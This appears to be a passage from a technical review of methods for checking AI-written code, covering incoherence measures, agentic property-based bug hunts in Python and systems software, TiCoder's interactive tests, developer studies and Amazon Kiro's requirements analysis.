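Testers can also compare several model-written programs without writing any properties. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) sample programs from a model and look for inputs on which the programs' outputs differ. For a given task, they define *incoherence*, *I*, as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly generated input. The *error*, *E*, is the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input.

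If two programs disagree and only one output can be correct, at least one program must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is no greater than the sum of their individual error probabilities, so

I ≤ 2E

An incoherence of 30% therefore means that the error is at least 15%. Calculating this doesn't require knowing the right output. But the argument depends on each input having exactly one correct output. If a task allows results in any order, two correct programs can return different outputs.

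Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, sampling ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On the remaining error tasks, the programs mostly gave the same wrong answers or differed too rarely to be detected. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised detection by only eight percentage points. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

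The bound works in only one direction: high incoherence proves that there is error, but low incoherence does not rule it out. The request to remove duplicates shows why. Suppose that a model sometimes writes a program that keeps one copy of each value and sometimes one that drops every repeated value. On lists that contain a repeated value, the figures would be:

| Programs that keep one copy | Incoherence | Error if the user wants one copy | Error if the user wants repeats dropped |
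|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | 80% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Incoherence falls to zero as the model becomes more consistent, whether or not its choice matches what the user wants. A majority vote would keep one copy in the last three rows and let the void tickets through every time.

In Haing and colleagues' experiment with missing requirements, the model nearly always made the same choice in all its programs for a problem, which suggests that the case in the last row is common. Sampling from several models would reveal the ambiguity if their defaults differed. The disagreement would not show which default was right, but it would identify a specific input to ask the user about, such as a list with a repeated ticket number.

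## Bug hunts in released software

When a test fails on released software, the software's maintainers can decide whether the test has found a bug. Researchers can then measure a tester's precision, the share of its reports that describe real bugs, but not its detection rate.

### A hundred Python packages

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agent that Shukla and colleagues later adapted as their code-derived baseline. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code that sets out six steps. It works out whether its target is a file, a module or a single function, then reads the code, the documentation and the places where other code calls the target. It proposes properties, turns the most promising into Hypothesis tests, runs them and examines the results. Finally, it writes a report on anything it judges to be a real bug.

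Most of the prompt's safeguards are in the fifth step. When a test fails, the agent works through the checklist that Shukla and colleagues later reused and revises the test if the failure looks like a false alarm. When a test passes, the agent has to consider whether it checks anything. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

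The prompt's main rule is "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have". This should prevent false alarms from plausible properties that the code doesn't explicitly claim, such as the ban on `"IIII"` in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. But a misreading repeated in the code, its comments and its callers would look like a well-supported property.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules of 100 Python packages. They picked 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules, at a total cost of about $5,500.

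To estimate how many reports were right, the researchers had the same model score them all, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and reviewed those themselves. They judged 28 of the 50 to be valid bugs (56%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 70%) and 16 to be worth reporting. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by the same researchers, describes the 50 as "manually selected". The paper's description is more detailed and probably correct, but if the researchers chose the reports by hand, the 56% would be hard to generalise.

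Even with a random sample, the 56% applies only to reports that had passed a first filter. The paper extends it to all 984 reports to get a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. If none of the lowest-scoring fifth were valid, the overall share would be 45% and the cost about $12.40. Neither cost includes the time people spend reading reports.

The reports were difficult to judge. Before discussing their verdicts, the two reviewers agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A revised scoring scheme picked out better reports, and 18 of the 21 with the top score were valid.

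### From a property to a fix

One of the confirmed bugs was in NumPy. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The model knew this from general mathematics, and the documentation, by naming the distribution, ties the function to that definition. In simplified form, the agent's test was:

```python
import numpy
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

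@given(st.floats(1e8, 1e15), st.floats(0.1, 10.0))
def test_wald_is_never_negative(mean, scale):
    draws = numpy.random.wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
    assert draws.min() >= 0
```

The test failed for a mean of 100 million and a scale of about 1.1, where some samples were negative. The agent's report suggested replacing negative samples with zero. That patch would have passed the test, which accepts zero, although zero is not a possible value either. In a later run, recorded in Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, the agent wrote the stricter condition `samples > 0` and found that the function also returned zeros. It then suggested returning a tiny positive number instead.

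The second patch would pass both tests and still be wrong, because it only hides the bad samples. Positivity is a weak property that even a function that always returned 1 would satisfy, just as an empty list satisfied GPT-4's rule about common elements.

Maaz and colleagues found the actual cause themselves. The code subtracted two large, nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. For instance, a calculator that kept only four digits would round both 1,234.4 and 1,233.6 to 1,234, so subtracting them would give 0 instead of 0.8. The researchers rearranged the formula to avoid the subtraction, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. NumPy included the fix in version 2.3.4.

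### Properties that the maintainers did not share

The researchers reported four more bugs to maintainers. They chose all five for being interesting. Two led to merged patches. In one, a function for splitting a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over, and in the other, colour codes were missing a closing parenthesis.

In the third case, a function in an Amazon cloud tool gave every list the same hash, a short code that is supposed to identify the list's contents. The agent tested the property that any two different lists should have different hashes. Its suggested patch sorts the elements before hashing them, as the original code had tried to do, so `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` would still share a hash, and the agent's test could fail on the repaired function. The property was too strict, but it exposed a real fault, and the researchers submitted a patch for it.

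The remaining report concerned dateutil, a Python date library that can calculate the date of Easter. The agent required Easter to fall on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the library returned 19 April, a Friday, under one setting and 5 May under another. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The first setting gives the date in the old Julian calendar, while Python works out weekdays with the modern Gregorian one. The two calendars will be 16 days apart in 2480, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is the same day as 5 May in the Gregorian, a Sunday. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May, as it did in 2024. The agent's suggested patch would have raised an error for both correct answers.

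The property "Easter is on a Sunday" led to a false alarm, although it sounds safe and the agent had read the code and its documentation before writing it. Maaz and colleagues describe a similar false alarm in the requests library, where the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a dictionary. A maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to, but the explanation was in a discussion thread, not in the code.

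### Compilers, databases and system software

Naziri and colleagues extended the same agent beyond ordinary Python packages, testing two programs from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and LLM serving engines, which run language models for many users at once. To adapt the agent, they changed only 32 of the prompt's 290 lines. For the three domains where a test can't just call a Python function, they also wrote a short harness that runs the program and returns its output.

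Claude Opus 5 then tested 742 features, one at a time, without internet access or the projects' change history. Another agent discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before they reported it. They filed 180 reports:

| Domain | Reports | New and confirmed | Duplicates | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 50 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
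| LLM serving engines | 66 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 1 |
| Databases | 32 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| System software | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compilers | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 180 | 65 | 44 | 68 | 3 |

The 44 duplicates are bugs that someone else reported before the agent found them, but after the model's training data ended. The model could not have learned about them in training, so they are real discoveries, though they were of no use to the maintainers. Of the other 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and fixed 23 of those bugs.

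Maintainers rejected only three reports, but they saw only what was left after the second agent's filtering and the researchers' own checks. Precision in the two studies depends heavily on how much filtering came first:

| What the reviewers judged | Who judged | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of finished tests, unfiltered (Naziri and colleagues) | Researchers | 9 of 30 |
| Agent's reports, without the lowest-scoring fifth (Maaz and colleagues) | Researchers | 28 of 50 |
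| Agent's reports with the top score (Maaz and colleagues) | Researchers | 18 of 21 |
| Reports that researchers had read and reproduced (Naziri and colleagues) | Maintainers | 109 of 112 |

The rows involve different programs and models, so they are not stages of one process. The last row also leaves out the 68 pending reports. Maintainers may find it easier to ignore a weak report than to reject it, and if all 68 were wrong, the share of real bugs would fall to 61%.

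Other kinds of AI bug hunt need heavy filtering too. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system that checks bug reports by running code meant to trigger the bugs. It identified 121 new bugs from more than two thousand candidate reports on 12 large systems, including Firefox and SQLite, and developers confirmed 108 of the bugs.

Filtering can also lose bugs. While testing PyTorch's `ifftshift` function, the agent found and reported a failure on calls with no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls. A team that kept the tests and ignored the reports would have missed the bug.

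### Wrong results that nobody had checked

Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 produced wrong results, and only 24 caused crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. A tool that detects only crashes would have missed most of them.

A typical example is a bug in the database ArangoDB, whose `SUBSTITUTE` function replaces one piece of text with another. The agent's test compared this function with Python's `replace` method on random strings. Given an empty string to search, ArangoDB returned a null value and a warning instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the day after the report. In all, 41% of the agent's tests compared a result with a second run or a second implementation, so the tester did not always have to know the right answer.

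This also helped in the PostgreSQL test mentioned earlier, which compares two of the server's functions. One, `nth_value`, returns the *n*th value from a range of rows near the current one, and a query can exclude rows that tie with the current row. In the failing case, the range held two rows, one of which was a tie. The other function returned the one remaining value, but `nth_value` returned nothing.

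PostgreSQL's existing tests never used `nth_value` with `EXCLUDE TIES`, so in June 2026 *Add EXCLUDE TIES window frame test coverage* (Choi, 2026) proposed new ones. These tests compare the server's output with a stored answer, so they help only if that answer is right. Someone who simply recorded the server's output could have stored the faulty result as the expected answer.

### Comparison with specialised fuzzers

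Compilers and databases have specialised fuzzers, tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Naziri and colleagues ran five of them for 12 hours each on 20 processor cores, and ran the agent's finished tests for the same time. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and GrayC found 4. The agent's tests also found 4, none of which either fuzzer had found.

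The agent's tests covered 73% to 79% as many compiler branches as MetaMut, and 85% as many PostgreSQL branches as the database fuzzer SQLancer. On PyTorch, they covered slightly more branches than the better of two fuzzers. The comparison is rough because each tool ran only once and, outside PyTorch, the agent's tests targeted only 30 features per program, while the fuzzers tested the whole program.

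Counting crashes also favours the fuzzers, because most of them look for crashes. SQLancer does check results, but only against one fixed rule, that when a query is split into parts, the results of the parts must add up to the result of the whole. It cannot check whether a particular function behaves as its manual describes. Naziri and colleagues therefore suggest using a fuzzer to supply the inputs and a language model to supply the properties, though they have not tried it.

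### Behaviour that is hard to observe

A clear rule and good inputs are of little use if testers can't tell whether the program followed the rule. Naziri and colleagues call this a problem of observability, meaning how much of a program's behaviour shows in its output. A test of a Python library function can check the returned result directly, but a test of a whole program can check only what the program prints.

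The main example is the job scheduler cronie, whose output never shows whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. The model took the rule from the manual but had to devise the workaround with 1,000 settings itself.

Cronie's schedule is much easier to test because a companion program, `cronnext`, lists when a job will run. A test can instantly compare several days of planned times with the manual, which is how the agent found the job that would have run on the wrong day. Despite cronie's low observability, maintainers confirmed all 13 of the agent's reports on it. Low observability probably did affect which bugs the agent found, since a fault in something the program never prints is unlikely to be among the 13.

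Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, another idea they have not tested. This should be easier for new software than for old, because a team that has an agent build a scheduler can also ask it for a command like `cronnext`.

### What carries over to AI-written software

People wrote and documented most of the software in these studies. Naziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the agent's tests checked a property taken from documentation and 14% checked one taken from code. These figures are approximate because language models assigned the labels, and two of the models agreed on the type of source for only 75% of a sample.

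"Documentation" here means a separate file, such as a manual, for 37% of the tests, and a docstring or text that the program prints for 41%. If the same model wrote a new program's code and docstrings together, both can contain the same misreading, even if every function has a docstring. Cronie's manual is better evidence of intent because it records decisions that people settled long ago and that users now rely on.

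Published standards are even more independent, because many competing programs have to follow the same text. In *CornerCase* (2026), a language model extracts individual constraints from internet standards and then writes tests close to their limits. This method found 42 bugs and inconsistencies in software for web traffic, email and other basic services. Some web servers, for example, accepted malformed addresses in requests. Extracting the constraints first, one section of the standard at a time, exposed up to 22 times as many anomalies as asking a model for tests directly.

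Software that changes quickly is more like a new program. For the LLM serving engines, documentation stated only 56% of the properties and code stated 38%. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three frameworks for building AI agents, whose documentation lags behind the code. The system works out valid inputs from the frameworks' type declarations and from how other projects use them, then judges suspicious results by looking up documentation, reading the source and inspecting the running program. It found 40 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Good documentation is evidently not essential, but the system also relies on other projects that use the software, and a program an agent has just written has none.

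*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agent-written software. Its system looked for bugs in four large programs that coding agents had built: a C compiler, a deep learning framework, an operating system and a database engine. Because a function's code may be wrong, the system works out what the function should do partly from the code that calls it. A language model then reasons through the function step by step, and the system reports a bug only if it can write a test that triggers it. It found 522 bugs, 339 of them in the compiler.

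One of the compiler's functions checks whether a word is a keyword of the C language. To save time, it rejects any word whose first letter is not on a list of 16, but the list omits "n", so the compiler doesn't recognise `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it copied the faulty list as a requirement. The specification based on the function's callers required the function to recognise all the standard keywords, which exposed the bug.

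A version of the system that used only each function's own code found 57 bugs in the compiler, while the full system found 339. That version also left out the step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the source of the specifications. The 522 bugs are less certain than those in the other hunts, because Ding and colleagues confirmed them with tests and did not ask the programs' developers.

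Even these agent-written programs could be checked against well-established behaviour. The C standard defines how the compiler should behave, and the system could compare the compiler's output with GCC's. The database engine had an existing database, DuckDB, as a reference, and the framework's developers had already compared the framework with PyTorch. Where no reference exists, the system checks a program's results against specifications it inferred itself. If a function and its callers reflect the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted, those specifications probably will too.

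## Studies of developers who write or approve the checks

Only the person who asked for the software can make sure the specification matches what they intended, but many people do little checking of any kind. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports how researchers said they had checked AI-written code. About 53% said they had run the code to see whether it worked, 19% said they had read it, and fewer than 3% mentioned a test suite.

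### Asking about one example at a time

TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, introduced, asks the user for very little:

1. A language model writes many programs for the same request, along with many tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test's expected output is right.
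4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function need not handle that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with a yes or a no, and may ask another question.
6. It shows the user the remaining programs and the approved tests.

Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." A model could reasonably write any of these:

```python
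from collections import Counter

def common_a(x, y):
    return sorted(set(x) & set(y))

def common_b(x, y):
    return [n for n in x if n in y]

def common_c(x, y):
    return sorted((Counter(x) & Counter(y)).elements())
```

The first returns each shared value once. The second keeps every element of the first list that also appears in the second list. The third matches elements in pairs, so a value appears twice only if both lists contain it twice.

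| Lists | `common_a` | `common_b` | `common_c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[2, 2]` | `[2, 2]` |
| `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[2, 2]` | `[2]` |

If a test passes on *p* programs and fails on *f*, TiCoder gives it the score

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test that expects `[2, 3]` for the first pair of lists scores 0, because all three programs pass. A test that expects `[2, 2]` for the second pair scores ½, so TiCoder would ask about it. In Lahiri's example the user says no, which leaves only `common_a`. If the user said yes, TiCoder would discard `common_a`, and a question about the third pair could then separate the other two.

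Users answer without reading a formula or a program. But the ranking, like the incoherence measure, relies on disagreement between programs. If every program keeps the repeated values, every test scores 0, and TiCoder's ranking doesn't favor the one question that would reveal the misreading. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, also asks its users questions with two options.

### The TiCoder experiment

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the idea with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. There were three short Python tasks:

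- check that a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore
- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0
- find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers

For each task the participants had to find the one correct program among five, or say that none was correct. The four wrong ones were GPT-3.5's own mistakes. Everyone did one task in each of three conditions, with up to 15 minutes per task, and could run the code:

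| | Five programs, no questions | Accept or reject two tests | Supply the output for two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), and so is the drop in self-reported mental load in both TiCoder conditions. The rise to 64% and the differences in time are not statistically significant.

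Some of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to choose from. A random pick is right 20% of the time among five programs and 25% to 33% of the time among the three or four that remained after correct answers. The researchers had also picked tests that each ruled out one or two of the wrong programs, so every correct answer narrowed the choice.

Supplying an output was harder than approving one. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the smallest missing number is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. On the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone rejected them. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

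The researchers also ran TiCoder on whole benchmarks, using the reference implementation instead of a person to answer its questions. On MBPP, one accept-or-reject question raised GPT-4's share of correct first choices from 67% to 82%, and five questions raised it to 84%. More questions could not have raised it above 87%, the share of tasks on which at least one of the model's 100 programs was correct.

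These models are all old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such short tasks, so TiCoder would have fewer wrong programs to discard. But even a perfect programmer can't know an unstated preference about repeated values. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models or a larger group.

### Why practised users find properties hard to write

A property covers every input, not just the few examples that answering questions settles, but somebody has to think of the property. For *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024), Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues conducted 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial technology firm that uses property-based testing heavily. Four were with people who maintain the firm's testing tools, and the rest were with people who use them. Those who gave their background had a median of six years' experience with the method.

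Even in this group, 16 of 30 said that writing specifications slowed them down. One called "not knowing what properties to test" the most common failure. Another described a server whose behaviour was too nuanced for neat logical rules, and a third said that hidden state, which can change between two calls to the same function, makes it harder to work out what the rules are. Mostly they used properties where a rule was easy to find:

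| Kind of property | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference implementation or a simplified model | 17 |
| Round trip | 11 |
| Textbook rules, such as the order of keys in a search tree | 11 |
| No crash or uncaught exception | 7 |

A new program that an agent has just written rarely has a reference implementation, so its owner can't count on the most popular kind.

The participants' other complaint was about generators. Seventeen participants needed inputs that satisfy some precondition, such as valid postal addresses or well-formed XML documents, which random choices almost never produce. Participants liked a tool at Jane Street that derives generators from data types, but a type seldom captures the whole precondition. One participant called writing the rest by hand "the biggest annoyance", and another had no idea what probabilities to set and guessed. Language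 models can write much of this code, but unsuitable generators also caused most of the missed bugs in PBT-Bench when models wrote properties.

Eleven participants admitted that they thought less than they should about whether their tests were good. Three of them had stopped improving a property once it caught a couple of bugs. The sample favored property-based testing. The interviewers research the technique themselves, and they found only two people who described themselves as critics of it.

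### Templates that ask for rules

Most developers have less practice than this, and a template with headings may help them. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python programs. One program suggests meeting times, and the other checks whether a set of requests fits the available resources. A third started straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest had a longer template that also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

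| Written before coding | Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | Failure rate on tests of invariants | Error in predicting own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 93% | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85% | 6 points too high |
| Long template | 11.4 | 31% | 22 points too low |

Everyone had also written at least five tests, with ChatGPT's help if they wanted it, and had confirmed that their program passed them. The programs in the first group still failed 65% of the hidden tests.

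The long template made people decide things that the task description left open, without giving them any new facts. Afterwards they trusted the code less, even though it was better. A simple comparison of the three groups is highly significant (p < 0.001). The evidence for the long template is weaker in a second model that adjusts for the task, with p = 0.029 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.205 after.

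The hidden tests also may not fully measure what the participants wanted. The researchers based them partly on "plausible domain rules", and the description of the meeting task says only that a slot should respect typical working hours, so someone who sensibly chose different hours could fail. The template's headings resemble the categories of hidden test, so they may have worked partly as hints. Only one of the 72 programs passed all 33 tests.

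### Properties in plain language

In *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (Xiong, Su and colleagues, 2026), the tester describes a property in structured plain language and a model turns it into code. Each description has a precondition, some steps and an expected result. One property for the file manager Amaze is that tapping a folder should open it. Its precondition is that a list item and the search button are on the screen. The steps are to pick an item whose name has no full stop and tap it, and the expected result is that the current path contains that name. A testing framework then taps around the app at random and checks the property whenever its precondition holds.

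GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each correctly translated 118 of 124 property descriptions into code (95%). In all six failures, the code referred to the wrong button or label on the screen. Another model then reworded each of the 118 successful descriptions in ten ways, and accuracy fell to about 88%. Some of the new errors were missing conditions, which can make a property raise false alarms or miss bugs.

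In a small study, ten graduate students wrote some properties as descriptions and others directly as code:

| | Description, then model | Code by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 273 seconds | 626 seconds |
| Correct properties | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The one failure with the model occurred because a student wrote "click" for a long click, and the model translated the description as written. But the students watched videos that showed the starting state, the steps and the result to check, so they did not have to think of any properties. Similarly, one of the researchers wrote the 124 descriptions in the main test from existing code. Xiong and colleagues therefore show that a model can remove most of the coding, but the tester still has to think of the properties, which people at Jane Street found the hardest part.

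For example, the Amaze property treats any name without a full stop as a folder, a mistake no translator can repair. A file called `README` would therefore set off a false alarm.

In *PropGen* (2026), the model also writes the plain-language properties, based on what it observes while exploring an app, and then translates them. This saves more work, but because the properties come from the app's behaviour, anyone who wants them to reflect intent has to review them.

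### Whether people notice a wrong property

At Jane Street, 18 of 30 participants brought up the value of properties in code review. One dreaded reading 10,000 lines of tests when a property would be much shorter, but some colleagues found example-based tests easier to follow. These last two views compare properties with other tests, so they don't show whether a short list of properties is easier to review than code, as supporters of specifications often say.

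Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw a series of short functions, each with its documentation and a model-written assertion about its output, and judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming the function was. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. More experience with programming, Python or assertions made no detectable difference.

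The widest gap was on a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion, with `ret` as the function's output:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion's right-hand side finds 1 twice in the first list and produces `[1, 1]`, so the assertion rejects a correct answer. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error, whereas 92% accepted the correct version. Roughly 14 people saw each assertion, so these percentages are imprecise. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching brackets, where most people rejected a correct assertion.

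Plain-language explanations did not help. People were less accurate with explanations that left out part of the assertion than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. A tool that shows users a summary of a property and hides the code could mislead them in the same way.

Every incorrect assertion in the experiment was too strict, so a reviewer who ran one on working code might soon see it fail. A property that shares the program's mistake would not fail this way. The experiment used GPT-3.5-era assertions about very short functions, and the researchers had neither expected its main result nor planned to test for it.

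Researchers have studied missing properties less. Kaufman and Murali asked people to rate how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, the correlation between these ratings and the share of faulty programs each assertion catches was 0.18. They take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the correlation is weak. Human reviewers had also missed five problems in the Dafny specifications that Lahiri tested, including the incomplete rule for shared elements.

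None of these studies had one group review a list of properties and another review the code, then compared what each group caught. None asked people to find a rule missing from a list of properties. Properties are plausibly easier to review because they are shorter, but there is little evidence that people review them more accurately.

Reviewers may do better with examples than with formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built PICK, which resembles TiCoder but works on regular expressions, access-control policies and a logic for rules about time. A model writes several candidate expressions, PICK computes cases where they differ, and the user judges those cases. In experiments, judging cases worked significantly better than looking at the candidates, and it helped people notice when no candidate was right. Prasad and colleagues also warn that answering many questions, even simple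 ones, tires people and leads to errors. A long list of properties could easily need more questions than anyone would answer carefully.

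## Specification-driven tools in use

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, combines many of the methods described above. A model turns the user's request into written requirements, and then into properties and property-based tests. Kiro can also question the user about unclear requirements before it writes any code. Nearly all the public detail about these features comes from Amazon, which sells subscriptions to Kiro. Amazon's description of the tool is useful, but its claims about effectiveness need separate evidence.

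### From a request to a counterexample

Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which gives each sentence a trigger and a response. Suppose a user asks for a chat application that remembers API keys, the secret codes that let a program use services such as OpenAI's. One requirement might read:

```text
WHEN a user saves an API key for a provider,
THE System SHALL return the same key when the user loads it.
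```

This form suits property-based testing, because the WHEN clause supplies the precondition and the SHALL clause supplies the property.

Dakwala, in *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, describes what happened when Amazon built such an application with Kiro. The tool derived a round-trip property from the requirement: for any provider name and any key, saving the key and loading it again should return the same key. In simplified form, the code and its test would look like this, using fast-check, a property-based testing library for JavaScript and TypeScript:

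```javascript
function readKeys() {
  return JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem("apiKeys") ?? "{}");
}
function saveApiKey(provider, key) {
  const keys = readKeys();
  keys[provider] = key;
  localStorage.setItem("apiKeys", JSON.stringify(keys));
}
function loadApiKey(provider) {
  return readKeys()[provider];
}

const text = fc.string({ minLength: 1 });
fc.assert(fc.property(text, text, (provider, key) => {
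  saveApiKey(provider, key);
  expect(loadApiKey(provider)).toBe(key);
}), { numRuns: 100 });
```

The test failed on its 75th input. Shrinking reduced that input to the provider name `__proto__` and a key consisting of a single space. Every ordinary JavaScript object has a link to a parent object, called its prototype, and `__proto__` is the name of that link. JavaScript ignores attempts to set this link to a string, so the application saved nothing and later returned the parent object instead of the key. Kiro fixed the code by storing the keys in an object that has no prototype, where `__proto__` is an ordinary name.

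Despite the post's title, Dakwala concludes that nobody could have exploited the bug, because the program discards the affected object straight after saving. A later change to the code might have made the bug dangerous.

A generator that picked characters at random would almost never produce `__proto__`, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ nine-character strings of ordinary keyboard characters. The test found it because fast-check's developers had put it on a list of strings that often cause trouble. Even with the list, a run of 100 inputs would miss it about a quarter of the time if the chance of drawing it was about 1 in 75.

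A model wrote the requirement, the property and the code, but the decisive input came from people who had never seen the application. Their independence helps more with coding mistakes than with misreadings.

When a property-based test fails, Kiro can fix the code or ask the user whether to change the code, the test or the requirement. It needs all three options because any of the three can be wrong. The `__proto__` failure came from the code, but dateutil's correct Easter dates failed a test because the property was wrong.

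### Analysing the requirements

In May 2026 Amazon added an optional step to Kiro that checks the requirements for faults before the design stage. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* illustrates the step with a requirement called "Delete Property", where the property is a building managed by its owner. Two of the requirement's five acceptance criteria conflict. One requires the platform to remove the record when the owner confirms the deletion, which is a hard deletion. The other requires a soft deletion, which hides the record from users but keeps it in the database for audits.

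The analysis begins with *refinement*, in which a model rewrites criteria that are vague or prescribe an implementation so that they describe observable behaviour. The model also works backwards from a successful deletion to identify what could prevent it. In the example, it rewrote three criteria and added three. The new version resolves the conflict in favour of soft deletion by hiding a deleted record from ordinary users and keeping it for administrators. One added criterion prohibits deleting any building with active leases.

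These changes are sensible, but they are also product decisions. Nobody had asked for the rule about leases, and an owner who has just sold a building might need to delete it while it still has tenants. Haeri and Ghelichi's tester made a similar guess when it required an error for `"IIII"`.

Next, a model *translates* each criterion into formal logic several times. For "remove the record", some translations might say that the record no longer exists after deletion, and others that it exists but users cannot see it:

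- deletion confirmed ⇒ ¬record exists
- deletion confirmed ⇒ record exists ∧ ¬visible to users

A solver then groups the translations by logical equivalence. Two translations belong together if they agree in every possible situation, even if they use different wording. Kiro measures how widely the translations are spread across the groups with *semantic entropy*. If a share pᵢ of the translations falls into group *i*, the usual formula for entropy is

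H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is zero when all the translations agree, and rises as they scatter. Kiro compares it with a lower and an upper threshold. With ten translations and invented thresholds of 0.5 and 2 bits, the outcomes would be:

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | What Kiro does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 bits | Accepts the translation |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 bits | Accepts the majority's translation |
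| 6 and 4 | 0.97 bits | Asks the user |
| Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 bits | Rejects the translations, so the criterion needs rewording |

Kiro writes the question by working out a situation in which the two largest groups disagree and describing it in plain language. Here it would ask whether "remove the record" means that the record is gone (A) or hidden but retained (B). Option A always keeps the requirement as it is, and option B always changes it in a specific way.

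Like TiCoder, this method relies on disagreement, so it misses a requirement that the model misreads the same way every time. The order of the steps can also hide a choice from the user. Amazon's post gives "remove the record" as an example of wording that prompts a question about ambiguity, but in the same post, the refinement step replaces that phrase before translation begins. If the steps run in that order, the model chooses soft deletion during refinement without asking the user.

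### Finding conflicts and gaps

Once Kiro has a translation of every criterion, it gives the whole set to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Kiro's example is an online shop with five rules:

1. If a customer submits an order and the stock is available, fulfil the order.
2. If a customer submits an order and the stock is not available, put it on backorder.
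3. Never put an order on backorder.
4. If a customer cancels an order, refund all its payments.
5. Never fulfil an order that is cancelled and refunded.

Rules 2 and 3 conflict whenever stock runs out, which a careful reader would probably notice. A less obvious conflict arises when a customer resubmits an order that the shop has already cancelled and refunded. If stock is available, rule 1 requires the shop to fulfil the order, but rule 5 forbids it. The solver returns the smallest set of rules that cannot all hold together, so the user doesn't have to search for the cause.

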